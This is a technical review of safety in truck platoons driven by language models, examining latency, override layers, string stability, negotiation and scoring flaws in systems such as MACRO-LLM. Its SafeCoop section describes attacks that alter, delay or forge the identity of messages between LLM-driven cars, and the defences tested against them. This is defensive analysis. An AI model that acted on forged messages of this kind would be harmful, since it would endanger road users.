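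The gap errors reported for MACRO-LLM therefore show how well the vehicles would drive if decisions took no time, and the real delay could change the outcome greatly. Suppose two vehicles travel at 15 m/s, 20 m apart, and the one in front brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the follower holds its speed while it waits for an answer, it hits the other vehicle after four seconds at a relative speed of 10 m/s, two seconds before the first of its seven calls would return.

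The model would have to run about 65 times faster than reported to keep the follower at least 1 m behind a braking predecessor. If both vehicles brake equally hard to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 15 m for each second the follower delays. The gap can shrink by 19 m before it reaches the 1 m minimum, so the follower must start braking within 1.27 seconds. If the model makes one decision after another, the predecessor may brake just after the follower has read its sensors. The follower then responds only at the end of the next decision, so the delay can be almost twice the decision time. Each decision must therefore take at most 0.63 seconds, which leaves 0.09 seconds for each of its seven calls.

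Even this calculation uses an average, but a safety check needs an upper limit on its response time. MACRO-LLM's model can test up to ten candidate actions in one answer, and each failed candidate makes the answer longer, so the check is likely to be slowest when most actions are unsafe. Chen and colleagues do not report how much the response time varies.

### Would a local model solve the problem?

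Chen and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the network. They propose running smaller models locally, which they say would make each call about ten times faster, but they give no local measurements.

Judging by their own figures, most of the delay probably comes from writing the answer rather than from the network. Each vehicle's model writes about 712,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in a run, or 850 per call. At 5.99 seconds per call, that is about 140 tokens a second. A local model would have to write the answer too, and finishing it in 0.6 seconds would require about 1,400 tokens a second. Even then, seven calls would take 4.2 seconds.

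The two models that Chen and colleagues name as candidates for local use also control the platoon less accurately than GPT-4o. In Catch-up, the typical gap error was 1.24 m with GPT-4o, 1.89 m with Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters) and 3.52 m with Qwen3-flash.

Written reasoning creates a similar conflict, because it makes calculations more reliable but takes time. When Cui and colleagues timed GPT-4o-mini, the reasoning took 9.6 to 12.1 seconds, depending on the traffic scenario, and choosing the action and writing the message took another 0.9 to 1.4 seconds. A model that skips the reasoning is much faster, but in MACRO-LLM it would also skip the rollout and the feasibility check, which are part of the reasoning.

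### A slow planner above a fast controller

The other remedy is to run the language model less often. Chen and colleagues describe a two-layer design. The upper layer runs the full negotiation every few steps and stores the resulting plan. At every step, the lower layer compares the vehicle's state with preset safety thresholds. If the state is within them, the vehicle follows the stored plan. Otherwise a conventional controller, such as a PID, overrides the plan immediately.

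They tested four decision intervals in Catch-up with GPT-4o. The costs below are for one vehicle in one 60-second run. The gap error is the root-mean-square difference from 20 m, and the gap spread is the standard deviation of the gaps across the platoon, averaged over the run.

| Steps between decisions | Seconds between decisions | Calls | Gap error (m) | Gap spread (m) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
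| 1 | 0.5 | 837 | 1.237 | 0.409 | $17.18 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 280 | 1.408 | 0.564 | $5.05 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 167 | 1.319 | 0.524 | $3.05 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 83 | 1.443 | 0.634 | $1.48 |

Deciding every ten steps instead of every step cuts the cost of a minute of driving for all eight vehicles by 91.4%, from $137 to about $12. The gap error rises by only 17%, but the gap spread rises by 55%. Longer intervals do not always give worse results, since the gap error was 0.09 m smaller at five steps than at three. That difference may be chance. The standard deviation of the gap error between runs was 0.07 m when the vehicles decided at every step, and Chen and colleagues give no such figure for the longer intervals.

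The longest interval does save money, but it is still far too short for the language model. Each decision takes about seven calls, or 42 seconds, while the plan lasts only five seconds. The simulator must have paused in these runs too, for about eight minutes per minute of driving. For a decision to fit into the interval, a vehicle would have to keep each plan for 84 steps, and it would make fewer than two decisions in the whole run.

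Chen and colleagues suggest combining longer intervals with local models but did not test this. If a local model really were ten times faster, a decision would take 4.2 seconds and would just fit into a five-second interval. The plan would be based on measurements that were 4.2 seconds old when the vehicle started following it and 9.2 seconds old when the vehicle finished.

### How a plan goes out of date

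Small disagreements matter more when a plan lasts longer. MACRO-LLM's threshold for agreement is a difference of 0.1 m/s² between two vehicles' accelerations. That difference changes the gap by about 1 cm over one half-second step, but by 1.25 m over five seconds.

A plan can also become dangerous without any sudden braking. Suppose two vehicles are again travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m apart, and the follower plans to hold its speed for five seconds. Just after it commits, its predecessor begins to brake gently, at 1 m/s². When the plan ends, the gap is 7.5 m and the closing speed is 5 m/s. If the predecessor keeps braking at that rate, the follower needs 8.3 m of gap to match its speed, even under full braking, so the vehicles collide.

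To keep the 1 m minimum, the lower layer would have to start full braking by about 4.7 seconds, when the gap is still nearly 9 m. A threshold of 1 m would trigger braking far too late.

### The override now does the safety work

Between decisions, only the lower layer can respond to new danger, so the platoon's safety depends on when and how that layer intervenes. A fixed distance is a poor trigger. Suppose the override starts braking at 2.5 m/s² when the gap is 10 m. If the predecessor holds its speed, the override can remove at most 6.7 m/s of closing speed before the gap reaches 1 m. At an initial closing speed of 10 m/s, the vehicles would still collide at about 7 m/s. The trigger should therefore use the safe-gap formula, which a simple processor can evaluate thousands of times a second.

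A PID controller is also an odd choice for the override. It is normally used to hold a target, and its formula doesn't include the distance needed to stop. For example, when a follower is travelling at 25 m/s, 25 m behind a predecessor at 15 m/s, only immediate hard braking is safe. If the PID controller's target gap is 20 m, the current gap is 5 m too long, so the term for the present error adds acceleration while the term for the rate of change adds braking. Whether the vehicle brakes hard enough depends on the weights of these terms and on the accumulated past error. A PID controller can still be useful as a gentle backup if a separate check can replace its command with full braking.

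It is unclear whether Chen and colleagues used a PID controller in the experiment. They include one in the design, but when describing the test they mention only "a simple task-specific feasibility rule". They do not publish the rule or its thresholds. They also say the lower layer operates in milliseconds, but the simulator they used advances in half-second steps.

Simulation step length matters even for conventional controllers. SUMO's documentation warns that its CACC model is known to produce collisions at the default step of one second, and recommends a shorter step.

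Chen and colleagues conclude that the override gave reliable protection, because every run stayed within the benchmark's limits. But they do not report how often it acted. The runs did not test the override if it never acted, and if it acted often, the small gap errors may be due in large part to the lower layer. The second possibility is more plausible because a PID controller alone had a gap error of 1.467 m in the same scenario, almost the same as the two-layer design at ten steps. Running the lower layer with a fixed plan and no language model would have helped separate the two contributions.

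The experiment also tested only Catch-up, so it does not show how well a five-second plan would work in Slow-down, where all eight vehicles must lose speed together, or in an emergency stop.

### Driving while the model thinks

The vehicle does not have to wait if both layers run at the same time. *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for cars that meet at junctions, merge or change lanes. The fast layer processes the sensor data, plans a path as a series of points and uses PID controllers to steer, accelerate and brake. It can drive without help from the slow layer.

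The slow layer uses two small models. One, with 4 billion parameters, takes the camera image and a description of the surroundings and chooses a direction and one of four speed instructions: stop, slower, keep or faster. If the system predicts a conflict with other cars, the other, a language model with 3 billion parameters, negotiates with them. Its messages may contain at most 18 words, because longer ones take longer to generate, and may not specify exact speeds. The fast path planner uses the most recent instructions without waiting for new ones.

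Liu and colleagues tested the effect of delay in the merging scenarios. Their driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with each collision. When the simulation included the time the models took, the score fell by 6.62% but stayed above 90 out of 100. They do not give the delay in seconds, and they report no such test for junctions or lane changes, where the system scored lower even without delay.

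Their check on the negotiated decisions is faster than MACRO-LLM's because it relies less on the language model. After each round, every car's path planner calculates the path it would follow, and a formula scores the combined paths for safety and efficiency. The language model judges only whether the cars agree. Adding the safety and efficiency scores to the negotiation raised the share of fully successful tasks from 65% to 74%, and adding the agreement score raised it to 80%.

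These scores are only advice for the next round, so they cannot veto an unsafe path. The fast layer is not a dependable safeguard either, since only 13% of tasks were fully successful with negotiation switched off. If the slow layer's answer is late, the car can keep driving, but it loses the coordination that prevented most of the failures. A platoon's safety override has to work even when the slow layer gives no answer.

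### Training a small model to copy a large one

Another way to save time is distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a large model's answers. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the 2025 study, used GPT-4o-mini as the large model and gave it written advice that the cars had worked out after earlier failures. Cui and colleagues collected GPT-4o-mini's decisions from successful runs and trained DistilGPT2, a far smaller model, to produce the same commands and messages without written reasoning.

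The small model took 0.14 to 0.45 seconds per decision, about 25 to 75 times faster than the large model, which took 10 to 13 seconds. Message length explains much of the variation in the small model's times. Decisions took 0.14 seconds with a 28-byte message and 0.44 seconds with messages of almost 300 bytes. A platoon could save time by exchanging short numerical messages.

The small model did not collide more often than its larger teacher model in any of the six scenarios. It had no collisions in four of them, collided in 3.3% of cases when leaving a motorway, and collided in 10% when it had to negotiate with an oncoming car to overtake a stopped truck. Its main weakness was excessive caution. When a stopped truck provided information about oncoming traffic, the small model completed 83% of overtaking manoeuvres and ran out of time on the rest, while the teacher completed 99%.

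These results are limited evidence of safety. Cui and colleagues tested each scenario 90 times, and 90 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%. The tests used the same six kinds of scenario that the small model trained on, so they do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. A decision takes 0.45 seconds, which leaves only 0.05 seconds to spare in each half-second step. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully accounted for delays, or for cars that make their decisions at different times.

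Distilling MACRO-LLM in this way would remove its check. The small model would learn from actions that had passed the large model's rollout, but it would not run a rollout before choosing its own actions. In an unfamiliar situation, it could choose an unsafe action, and nothing would test that action before the vehicle carried it out. A distilled controller therefore needs an external check more than the original does. Such a check adds very little delay because it only has to calculate stopping distances.

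None of these studies reports how fast its language model would run on a truck's computer, which adds further uncertainty. Cui and colleagues measured the small model's speed on an Nvidia A40, a graphics card designed for servers. A truck's computer has less power and cooling available, and must also process the sensor data.

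## Can every vehicle pass its own check while the platoon fails?

Even a fast external check on every truck tests each vehicle separately, comparing its planned action with its own gap, speed and braking limit. In Mair and Althoff's protocol, every vehicle keeps enough room for the hardest braking the vehicle ahead can manage. If the protocol's assumptions hold, these individual checks together ensure that no vehicle hits the one in front. They do not ensure smooth driving, because a vehicle can pass the check and still brake slightly harder than the one ahead did. MACRO-LLM's check is weaker and guarantees neither collision avoidance nor smooth driving.

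### A disturbance that grows by a tenth

Suppose the leader of a platoon travelling at 15 m/s varies its speed by 0.5 m/s either way in a smooth ten-second cycle. Each follower's speed varies 10% more than the speed of the vehicle ahead, so the *n*th vehicle's speed varies by 0.5 × 1.1ⁿ⁻¹ m/s either way. Each vehicle's hardest braking is its speed variation multiplied by 2π and divided by the length of the cycle.

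| Vehicle | Size relative to the leader's variation | Speed variation (m/s) | Hardest braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 4.2 | 2.09 | 1.31 |
| 22 | 7.4 | 3.70 | 2.32 |
| 23 | 8.1 | 4.07 | 2.56 |
| 32 | 19.2 | 9.60 | 6.03 |

The first 22 vehicles stay within the test task's braking limit of 2.5 m/s². The 23rd would have to brake harder than that to keep its full gap, so it loses part of the gap. No single vehicle causes this, since all of them amplify the disturbance equally. In an eight-vehicle test, the disturbance would only double and every vehicle would stay within its limits.

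Checking each vehicle against its own limits therefore cannot detect the problem early, but comparing neighbouring vehicles can. If each vehicle's speed varies more than that of the vehicle ahead, a long enough platoon will fail. The eight-truck simulation by Hammerl and colleagues followed this pattern.

### Twenty-two language models on a ring road

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from *Sustained Heterogeneity*, the ring-road study from August 2026. It copies a 2008 experiment in which 22 people were told to drive around a 230 m circle at about 30 km/h and keep a safe distance. Stop-and-go waves formed even though nothing obstructed the road.

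In the simulated version, each driver was a separate instance of GLM-4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Every half second, it received its own speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead, that vehicle's speed and brake lights, and the last five seconds of history. It then raised or lowered its target speed by up to 2 m/s. The vehicles could not communicate. For comparison, the researchers used vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard car-following formula.

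The 22 IDM vehicles averaged 7.8 m/s, with a standard deviation in speed below 0.001 m/s. When language models controlled all 22 vehicles, the average speed fell to 5.4 m/s and the standard deviation rose to 2.1 m/s. Waves travelled backwards through the traffic at about 19 km/h, close to the roughly 20 km/h measured among human drivers.

The researchers then mixed the two kinds of vehicle at four densities. The time gaps below assume even spacing and the target speed of 8.33 m/s.

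| Vehicles on the ring | Vehicles per km | Gap (m) | Time gap (s) | Language-model vehicles needed for a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 2.2 | No breakdown, even with all 10 |
| 14 | 60.9 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 11 |
| 18 | 78.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 9 |
| 22 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 5 |

At the highest density, traffic breakdowns increased abruptly with the number of language-model vehicles, from 3 of 10 runs with four to 6 of 11 with five and all 10 with six.

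The proposed mechanism has three stages. First, models in nearly identical situations choose slightly different speeds. In one run where all the vehicles started at the same speed and spacing, the target speeds differed by about 0.06 m/s after half a second. Second, these differences shrink some of the gaps. In another run, the most affected car's gap fell from 5.8 m to 4.4 m in 5.4 seconds. Third, the safety software brakes hard to protect the shortened gap, the next car has to react, and a wave of braking travels back through the platoon.

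### Careful reasoning, unstable traffic

The models took safety into account in their written reasoning. Across 39,600 decisions in three runs, they consistently weighed speed, gap and closing speed, but similar reasoning led to different actions. At one moment, three cars were travelling at 8.3 m/s with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 m and were closing slowly on the cars ahead. Two slowed by 0.1 m/s, while the third, which had the smallest gap, sped up by 0.5 m/s. In one run, 18% of decision cycles included at least one pair of cars in similar situations that changed speed in opposite directions.

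The prompt told each model never to hit the car in front, but did not mention waves or ask it to smooth the traffic. The results therefore show that a platoon does not become stable just because each vehicle manages its own gap. A model told to damp disturbances might do better, but the researchers did not test one.

The safety software prevented collisions but not the waves. With all protections on, the researchers recorded no collisions, although speeds varied by 2.1 m/s. They recorded 84 collisions with weaker protection and 7,848 with minimal protection, though the last figure probably counts the same contact at many time steps. The zero-collision result overstates the software's safety, because the simulator reset a car's speed to about 0.5 m/s if a gap fell below 0.2 m, which no brakes could do.

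### Is this a new kind of instability?

The researchers argue that the waves are specific to the language model, because they could not reproduce them by other means. Adding random noise to the accelerations of vehicles that follow the IDM car-following formula produced a speed variation of only 0.16 m/s, and noise that persisted from one moment to the next produced 0.37 m/s. Giving the vehicles different following distances, or a half-second delay, produced almost no variation. A second formula, the optimal velocity model, reached at most 0.04 m/s. Reducing the randomness of the language model's answers hardly reduced the variation, which was still 1.97 m/s at the lowest setting.

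These controls leave open the simpler explanation that the language models are string-unstable in the ordinary sense, because they react unevenly and hold each decision for half a second. The controls rule out string instability in two conventional formulas at particular settings, but not in the way the language models respond to a gap.

The safety software may also have contributed to the instability. *Sustained Heterogeneity* describes it as a clamp that only prevents collisions, but its supplement lists separate rules for ordinary driving, starting from low speed, closing gaps and emergency braking at up to 8 m/s². The researchers did not send random or rule-based speed changes through the same software, so the comparison does not separate its effect from the language model's. Either way, the combination was unstable, which is what matters to a platoon designer.

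### How far does a ring resemble a platoon?

The ring may exaggerate the problem, because a wave returns to the vehicles that started it, in this case about every 44 seconds, whereas in an open platoon it leaves the platoon after passing the last vehicle. When the researchers doubled the ring's length and kept the same spacing, traffic became more stable. With 27% of the vehicles controlled by language models, none of three runs on the longer ring broke down completely, compared with all ten on the shorter one.

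The vehicles on the ring also had no radio and no leader. The researchers expect communication to reduce the waves, particularly with a designated leader, but have no experimental evidence for this.

The 20 m gap in the eight-vehicle task is closest in distance to that of the sparsest ring, where traffic never broke down. But at 15 m/s that gap is 1.33 seconds, closer to the 1.4 seconds on the 14-vehicle ring, where traffic broke down once 11 vehicles used language models. The time gap is probably the better guide, because a faster vehicle travels further before it can react. Every vehicle in MACRO-LLM uses a language model, so the 14-vehicle result is concerning, although it comes from a single model without communication.

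### How MACRO-LLM settles conflicting proposals

MACRO-LLM's vehicles do communicate. Because they all propose accelerations for themselves and their neighbours at the same time, the proposals can conflict. If two vehicles disagree, each language model analyses the disagreement, assigns weights to the proposals and calculates

new acceleration = own weight × own proposal + neighbour's weight × neighbour's proposal + distant weight × trend among distant vehicles

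The vehicle then runs a new rollout on the result and sends it out again. It repeats this until the neighbours agree or three rounds have passed. The language model chooses the weights itself, and the published prompt has only a placeholder for the rules the model should follow.

The distant trend comes from summary statistics. Each vehicle sends its neighbours a weighted average and variance of the states it knows about, with a weight of 1 for a vehicle one place away, ½ for a vehicle two places away, and so on. With these summaries, each vehicle's input stayed at 34,000 to 37,000 tokens per step as the platoon grew from 8 to 32 vehicles. Sending every vehicle's raw state would have increased it from 41,000 to 72,000.

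The summary statistics help the language model. In Catch-up, the typical gap error was 1.24 m with them and 3.89 m without them. Giving every vehicle the full state of the platoon but no statistics reduced the error only to 3.15 m, so GPT-4o apparently made poor use of the raw data.

But an average can hide a dangerously short gap. Suppose the next three vehicles ahead have gaps of 20 m and the fourth has a gap of 8 m. With the weights above, the average is 18.6 m and the standard deviation is 3.9 m. The standard deviation is a warning sign, but it does not show which vehicle has the short gap.

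Chen and colleagues use the variance to measure how misleading the average might be. They prove that replacing the individual states with their average changes the true outcome by at most a constant times the variance, and that separate averages for the vehicles ahead and behind never loosen this limit. The proof assumes that the first-order effects of the deviations cancel out. This would be true if each vehicle's influence were proportional to its weight, but nothing guarantees that. The limit also does not account for errors in the language model's own rollout.

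Each round carries information one vehicle further, so a three-round negotiation reaches four places in each direction. In a 32-vehicle platoon, information from the leader could reach the last vehicle in eight decisions, or 4 seconds of simulated time, compared with 15.5 seconds if each vehicle reacted only to its predecessor's previous move. Within a single decision, however, the first vehicle receives no information about any vehicle beyond the fifth. Chen and colleagues argue that three rounds are enough for eight vehicles because treating the front and rear separately halves the distance. This is true for a vehicle in the middle, but the first vehicle is still seven places from the last.

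### Is the final action checked?

After the last round of negotiation, the vehicle weights the proposals once more to produce its final acceleration. Chen and colleagues don't describe any rollout or feasibility check on that acceleration.

Averaging can turn a safe proposal into an unsafe action. In an earlier example, a follower at 16 m/s was 20 m behind a predecessor at 15 m/s, and the strongest acceleration that passed the safe-gap test was about 1.4 m/s². Suppose this follower proposes 1 m/s², while the vehicle behind it recommends 2.5 m/s² to widen the gap between them. With equal weights, the result is 1.75 m/s², which fails the test. The vehicle behind could not have calculated the limit because it observes only its immediate neighbours, so it has no data on the speed of the vehicle two places ahead.

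A second problem is that each rollout relies on the neighbours' expected actions, and the final weighting may change those actions too. If a vehicle's rollout has its predecessor holding its speed, but the predecessor brakes at 1.25 m/s², the predicted gap is 0.6 m too long after one second. The error is negligible if the vehicles have agreed to within 0.1 m/s², but it can be large when the three rounds end without agreement, which is also when the vehicles are most likely to be in difficulty.

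An external check on the final number would solve the first problem. It would also solve the second if it allowed for the vehicle ahead braking as hard as it can, because the check would then not depend on any agreement.

### What the proof about scores proves

Chen and colleagues prove that the negotiation ends within the maximum number of rounds, and that the quality of a vehicle's proposal never falls from one round to the next. The first result is true of any process with a fixed limit. The second follows because they assume that each vehicle keeps its best earlier proposal among the candidates and selects the one with the highest score, so the new choice cannot score lower than the old one.

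The scores are the language model's own estimates. The proof links them to quality by assuming an ideal model that ranks proposals by their true quality. A model that confuses the vehicle in front with the one behind could give a dangerous proposal a high score, keep it through all three rounds and still satisfy the rule that scores never fall.

The argument also treats the score of an old proposal as fixed, although neighbours revise their plans between rounds. Holding speed may be a good plan while the predecessor intends to hold its speed, but a bad one after the predecessor decides to brake. The published prompt also replaces the old proposal with the weighted average and contains no instruction to compare the two. The result concerns only each vehicle's own score, so it would not rule out a growing disturbance even if every estimate were correct.

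### Results with up to 32 vehicles

Chen and colleagues tested longer platoons in Catch-up with GPT-4o. In all of them, the vehicles settled at the target within 40 seconds.

| Vehicles | Gap error (m) | Gap spread (m) | Speed error (m/s) | Speed spread (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.237 | 0.409 | 0.721 | 0.203 |
| 16 | 1.003 | 0.493 | 0.749 | 0.355 |
| 24 | 0.908 | 0.520 | 0.664 | 0.382 |
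| 32 | 0.728 | 0.433 | 0.628 | 0.397 |

As before, errors are root-mean-square values and spreads are standard deviations across the platoon. The platoon of 32 vehicles had more total error than the platoon of 8, although its gap error was 41% lower. Chen and colleagues explain that a longer platoon contains a larger share of vehicles that are already stable, which lowers the average error. Multiplying the mean squared error by the number of vehicles removes this effect and gives a total that rises from 12.2 to 17.0 m².

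The speed spread is more informative. It would have roughly halved if the added vehicles had stayed undisturbed, because the same deviations would have been averaged over four times as many vehicles. But it nearly doubled, so the disturbance must have reached many of the added vehicles. The disturbance did not necessarily grow as it travelled, because the spread also rises when vehicles make the same speed change one after another.

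These averages could also hide a near-collision. A 60-second run with 32 vehicles contains 3,840 gap measurements. If one vehicle spent 2.5 seconds at a gap of 1 m and every other gap matched its target, the gap error would be 0.69 m, lower than the 0.73 m in the table. Probably nothing this extreme happened, since Chen and colleagues' plots show bounded oscillations. To test string stability, they would need to report each vehicle's largest speed deviation and compare it with that of the vehicle ahead.

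### Scoring the joint plan

One answer to the problem of local checks is to evaluate all the vehicles' actions together. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoLMIN*, take this approach for cars that cross junctions, merge and change lanes. The cars negotiate only when the software predicts a conflict. They speak in a fixed order, and a small language model suggests several joint plans, each of which includes an action for every car. A conventional path planner calculates where the cars would go under each plan, and the system scores the result:

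score = 0.5 × safety + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.3 × consensus

The planned paths determine the safety and efficiency scores, and a language model judges the consensus. Negotiation stops when a plan scores at least 0.85, or after three rounds. If a round fails, a language model suggests changes, such as yielding or slowing down. If negotiation continues beyond two rounds, a larger model looks for cars that repeat the same poor proposal.

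Evaluating the joint plan removes a weakness of MACRO-LLM, where vehicles check their actions separately and then average them. But the score does not make safety a requirement. A plan with a safety score of 0.7 reaches an overall score of 0.85 if its other two scores are perfect. If no plan reaches the threshold, the vehicles carry out the highest-scoring one, which may be unsafe.

In simulations without pedestrians or cyclists, CoLMIN succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 80% for CoLMDriver, the earlier system by Liu and colleagues. With pedestrians and cyclists, CoLMIN succeeded in 67% and CoLMDriver in 63%. The largest difference was in lane changes, where CoLMIN succeeded in 63% and CoLMDriver in 50%, but this may be only one extra success in eight runs, because all the lane-change rates are close to multiples of one eighth. In a separate comparison, considering several plans instead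 of one raised the success rate from 54% to 65%, and adding feedback after failed rounds raised it to 78%. Joint evaluation evidently helps, but CoLMIN still fails in about a fifth of runs, so it does not guarantee safety. Huang and colleagues did not test it on platoons.

### Confused, late and missing messages

Negotiation also creates new ways for one vehicle's mistake to affect another. Chen and colleagues describe the language model mixing up actions when a prompt has vehicle 2 propose one to vehicle 1 and another to vehicle 3. For example, vehicle 2 might want more room on both sides and ask vehicle 1, ahead, to accelerate at 1 m/s² and vehicle 3, behind, to brake at 1 m/s². If the model swaps the two values and both neighbours comply, each gap is 0.5 m shorter after one second instead of 0.5 m longer. With 20 m gaps, both actions could pass the neighbours' own checks.

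MACRO-LLM's check on senders and receivers catches misaddressed messages but misses a wrong number in a correctly addressed one. A safer program would store each recommendation in a separate field as soon as the model produces it, and compare it with the model's stated intention for that vehicle.

A message that was accurate when sent can mislead a follower that uses it later. If a predecessor starts braking at 2.5 m/s² just after sending its state, a follower that relies on that message one second later overestimates the predecessor's speed by 2.5 m/s and its position by 1.25 m. A timestamp lets the follower allow for the worst change since the message was sent, and its own radar can measure the actual gap. If messages stop arriving, the vehicles need larger gaps, as in Segata and colleagues' design.

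### False messages

In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone interferes with the messages between cars driven by language models. Four cars drove together in each of 32 simulated scenarios and described their surroundings and intentions to one another in ordinary language. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations such as collisions.

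| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions | Driving score with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cooperation | 55.9 | 72% | 0.51 | – |
| No communication | 34.7 | 56% | 1.04 | – |
| Lost messages | 39.6 | 58% | 1.49 | – |
| Delayed or repeated messages | 42.3 | 58% | 0.58 | 46.3 |
| Altered messages | 30.3 | 43% | 0.55 | 51.3 |
| Altered messages and false identities | 35.1 | 49% | 0.72 | 52.6 |

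Cars that received altered messages had a lower driving score than cars with no communication, but about half as many collisions between vehicles. They also completed less of their routes, possibly because false information often made them stop or hesitate. Lost messages caused the most vehicle collisions, more than having no communication. A car that receives only some of the information may assume there is no hazard because none was reported. Adding false identities to altered messages unexpectedly improved the score, which suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

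The defences use three checks. One looks for harmful content or intent, another compares each message with what the car's own sensors detect, and the third compares it with messages from other cars and the sender's earlier messages. The system averages the three results and ignores senders it rates as unreliable. When messages were altered, this recovered most of the lost performance, but the F1 score for detection, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was at most 67%. For lost messages, Gao and colleagues report no score with the defences in place in these results, and such a filter cannot supply the missing information.

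In a platoon, comparing messages with sensor readings is the most useful of the three checks, because radar can directly confirm a predecessor's speed and distance. Disagreement with the sensors should be enough to reject a message. If the three checks were averaged, good results on the other two could hide that disagreement. Comparing several sources is less helpful, since few other vehicles have a clear view of the same gap.

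No sensor can confirm in advance how hard the vehicle ahead is able to brake. In the earlier truck example, a reported braking limit reduced the required gap from 39 m to 13 m, so a false report could remove two thirds of the gap the truck needs. Digital signatures can show which vehicle sent the report, but not whether the report is true.

### Proving stability for the whole string

Control engineers can rule out growing disturbances by proving a property of a single vehicle. They calculate the ratio of a follower's speed variation to its predecessor's at every frequency. If this ratio never exceeds one, a disturbance cannot grow, however long the platoon is.

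For the optimal velocity formula in the eight-vehicle task, let S be the increase in preferred speed for each extra metre of gap, and let ω be 2π divided by the length of the cycle. For small disturbances and fixed weights α and β,

ratio² = (α²S² + β²ω²) / ((αS − ω²)² + (α + β)²ω²)

This is at most one for every cycle length if

α + 2β ≥ 2S

The task allows weights of 0 or 0.5, so the left side is at most 1.5. The preferred speed rises from 0 to 30 m/s as the gap grows from 5 to 35 m, so S averages 1 over that range. The curve is steeper in the middle, so at the 20 m target S is more than 1, the right side is more than 2, and the condition fails with every permitted choice of weights. If the curve is half a cosine wave, S is 1.57 at the target, and with both weights at 0.5 each vehicle amplifies a disturbance with a ten-second period by about 14%. This supports Chu and colleagues' suggestion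 that the formula itself contributed to their controllers' difficulties. Raising β to about 1.3 would satisfy the condition, ignoring delays and acceleration limits.

The same approach can work with machine learning. A neural network could choose only among weights that satisfy the condition, but the proof must then cover every permitted sequence of choices, because switching between individually stable settings can itself create instability. Another option is to learn a certificate and verify it with separate software, as Zhou and colleagues do. Their certificates show that the vehicles reach a target region and avoid unsafe states. To prove string stability as well, a certificate would have to limit how much a disturbance can grow on the way.

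No comparable equation describes how a language model turns a prompt into an acceleration. A more practical design lets the model choose a target speed or gap and leaves the acceleration to a controller with proven string stability. *Sustained Heterogeneity* describes an earlier system of this type, CoMAL, in which language models adjust the settings of the IDM formula about once a second and the formula calculates the acceleration ten times a second. The researchers expect this design to smooth out differences between the models' decisions, but they have not compared it with one in which the models set the acceleration directly.

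Preventing disturbances from growing as they pass down the platoon is not enough, because each vehicle's language model can add a new one. Suppose each of 32 vehicles adds a speed variation of 0.1 m/s and, in the worst case, these variations all coincide. If each vehicle passes on the full variation it receives, the last vehicle's speed varies by 3.2 m/s. If each passes on only 90%, the total stays below 1 m/s however many vehicles join.

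## What have tests shown, and what have they left unmeasured?

There is no proof that MACRO-LLM's check prevents collisions, so the evidence for it is experimental. Chen and colleagues ran the eight-vehicle platoon five times in each of the Catch-up and Slow-down scenarios and averaged the results. With GPT-4o, the platoon kept steadier gaps than any other system in the comparison. But the scores measure how well the vehicles kept to their targets, which is little indication of how close they came to a crash.

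### What the scores measure

The main score is the root-mean-square gap error:

gap error = √(average of (gap − 20 m)² over all vehicles and time steps)

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one vehicle 4 m off target adds as much as 16 vehicles each 1 m off. The gap spread, a standard deviation, measures only how much the gaps differ from one another. If all eight vehicles keep gaps of 25 m, the gap error is 5 m but the spread is zero. Speed error and speed spread work the same way, with the leading vehicle's speed as the target.

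The gap error does not show whether a gap is too short or too long. A vehicle 1 m behind its predecessor, nearly colliding, has the same 19 m error as one 39 m behind.

### Catch-up and Slow-down

Three of the rival systems also ran on GPT-4o. In LAMEN, each vehicle keeps private notes alongside its public messages. In ToM-Belief, each vehicle tracks what the others believe. In ChatEval, all the vehicles send messages at the same time and then receive a summary. The other three, DPPO, DMPO and IC3Net, are reinforcement-learning controllers, each trained for 15 million simulated steps.

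| Controller | Catch-up gap error (m) | Catch-up speed error (m/s) | Slow-down gap error (m) | Slow-down speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACRO-LLM (GPT-4o) | 1.237 | 0.721 | 0.496 | 3.310 |
| LAMEN | 1.891 | 0.648 | 0.923 | 3.385 |
| ChatEval | 5.495 | 2.113 | 3.062 | 5.708 |
| ToM-Belief | 5.514 | 4.409 | 0.641 | 4.681 |
| DPPO | 1.603 | 0.978 | 1.720 | 3.121 |
| DMPO | 4.765 | 0.534 | 2.226 | 3.059 |
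| IC3Net | 8.687 | 4.205 | 7.877 | 4.678 |

MACRO-LLM had the smallest gap error and the smallest gap spread in both scenarios. The spread was 0.409 m in Catch-up and 0.128 m in Slow-down. The gap error varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.068 m in Catch-up and 0.044 m in Slow-down.

Some of the figures for the rival methods are inconsistent with the definitions. The root-mean-square distance of a set of values from their average is never larger than their distance from any other number, so the spread cannot exceed the error. Yet LAMEN's gap spread in Catch-up is 3.320 m, with an error of 1.891 m, and DMPO's speed spread is 1.349 m/s, with an error of 0.534 m/s. At least one figure in each pair must be wrong or follow a different definition. Chen and colleagues' claim that MACRO-LLM's gap spread is 87.7% lower than LAMEN's relies on the first pair.

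The task itself probably causes most of the speed error in Slow-down. MACRO-LLM's speed spread there was only 0.238 m/s, so the eight vehicles travelled at nearly the same speed. An error of 3.3 m/s therefore implies a reference speed from outside the platoon, and the final target of 15 m/s fits the numbers well. A platoon that starts at 22.5 m/s and follows the planned deceleration perfectly is above 15 m/s for the first 30 seconds. Over the full minute, this gives a speed error of 7.5 / √6, or 3.06 m/s, almost exactly DMPO's score. Following the same plan 1.7 seconds late gives 3.31 m/s, which matches MACRO-LLM's score. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the error to MACRO-LLM prioritizing steady gaps over matching speeds.

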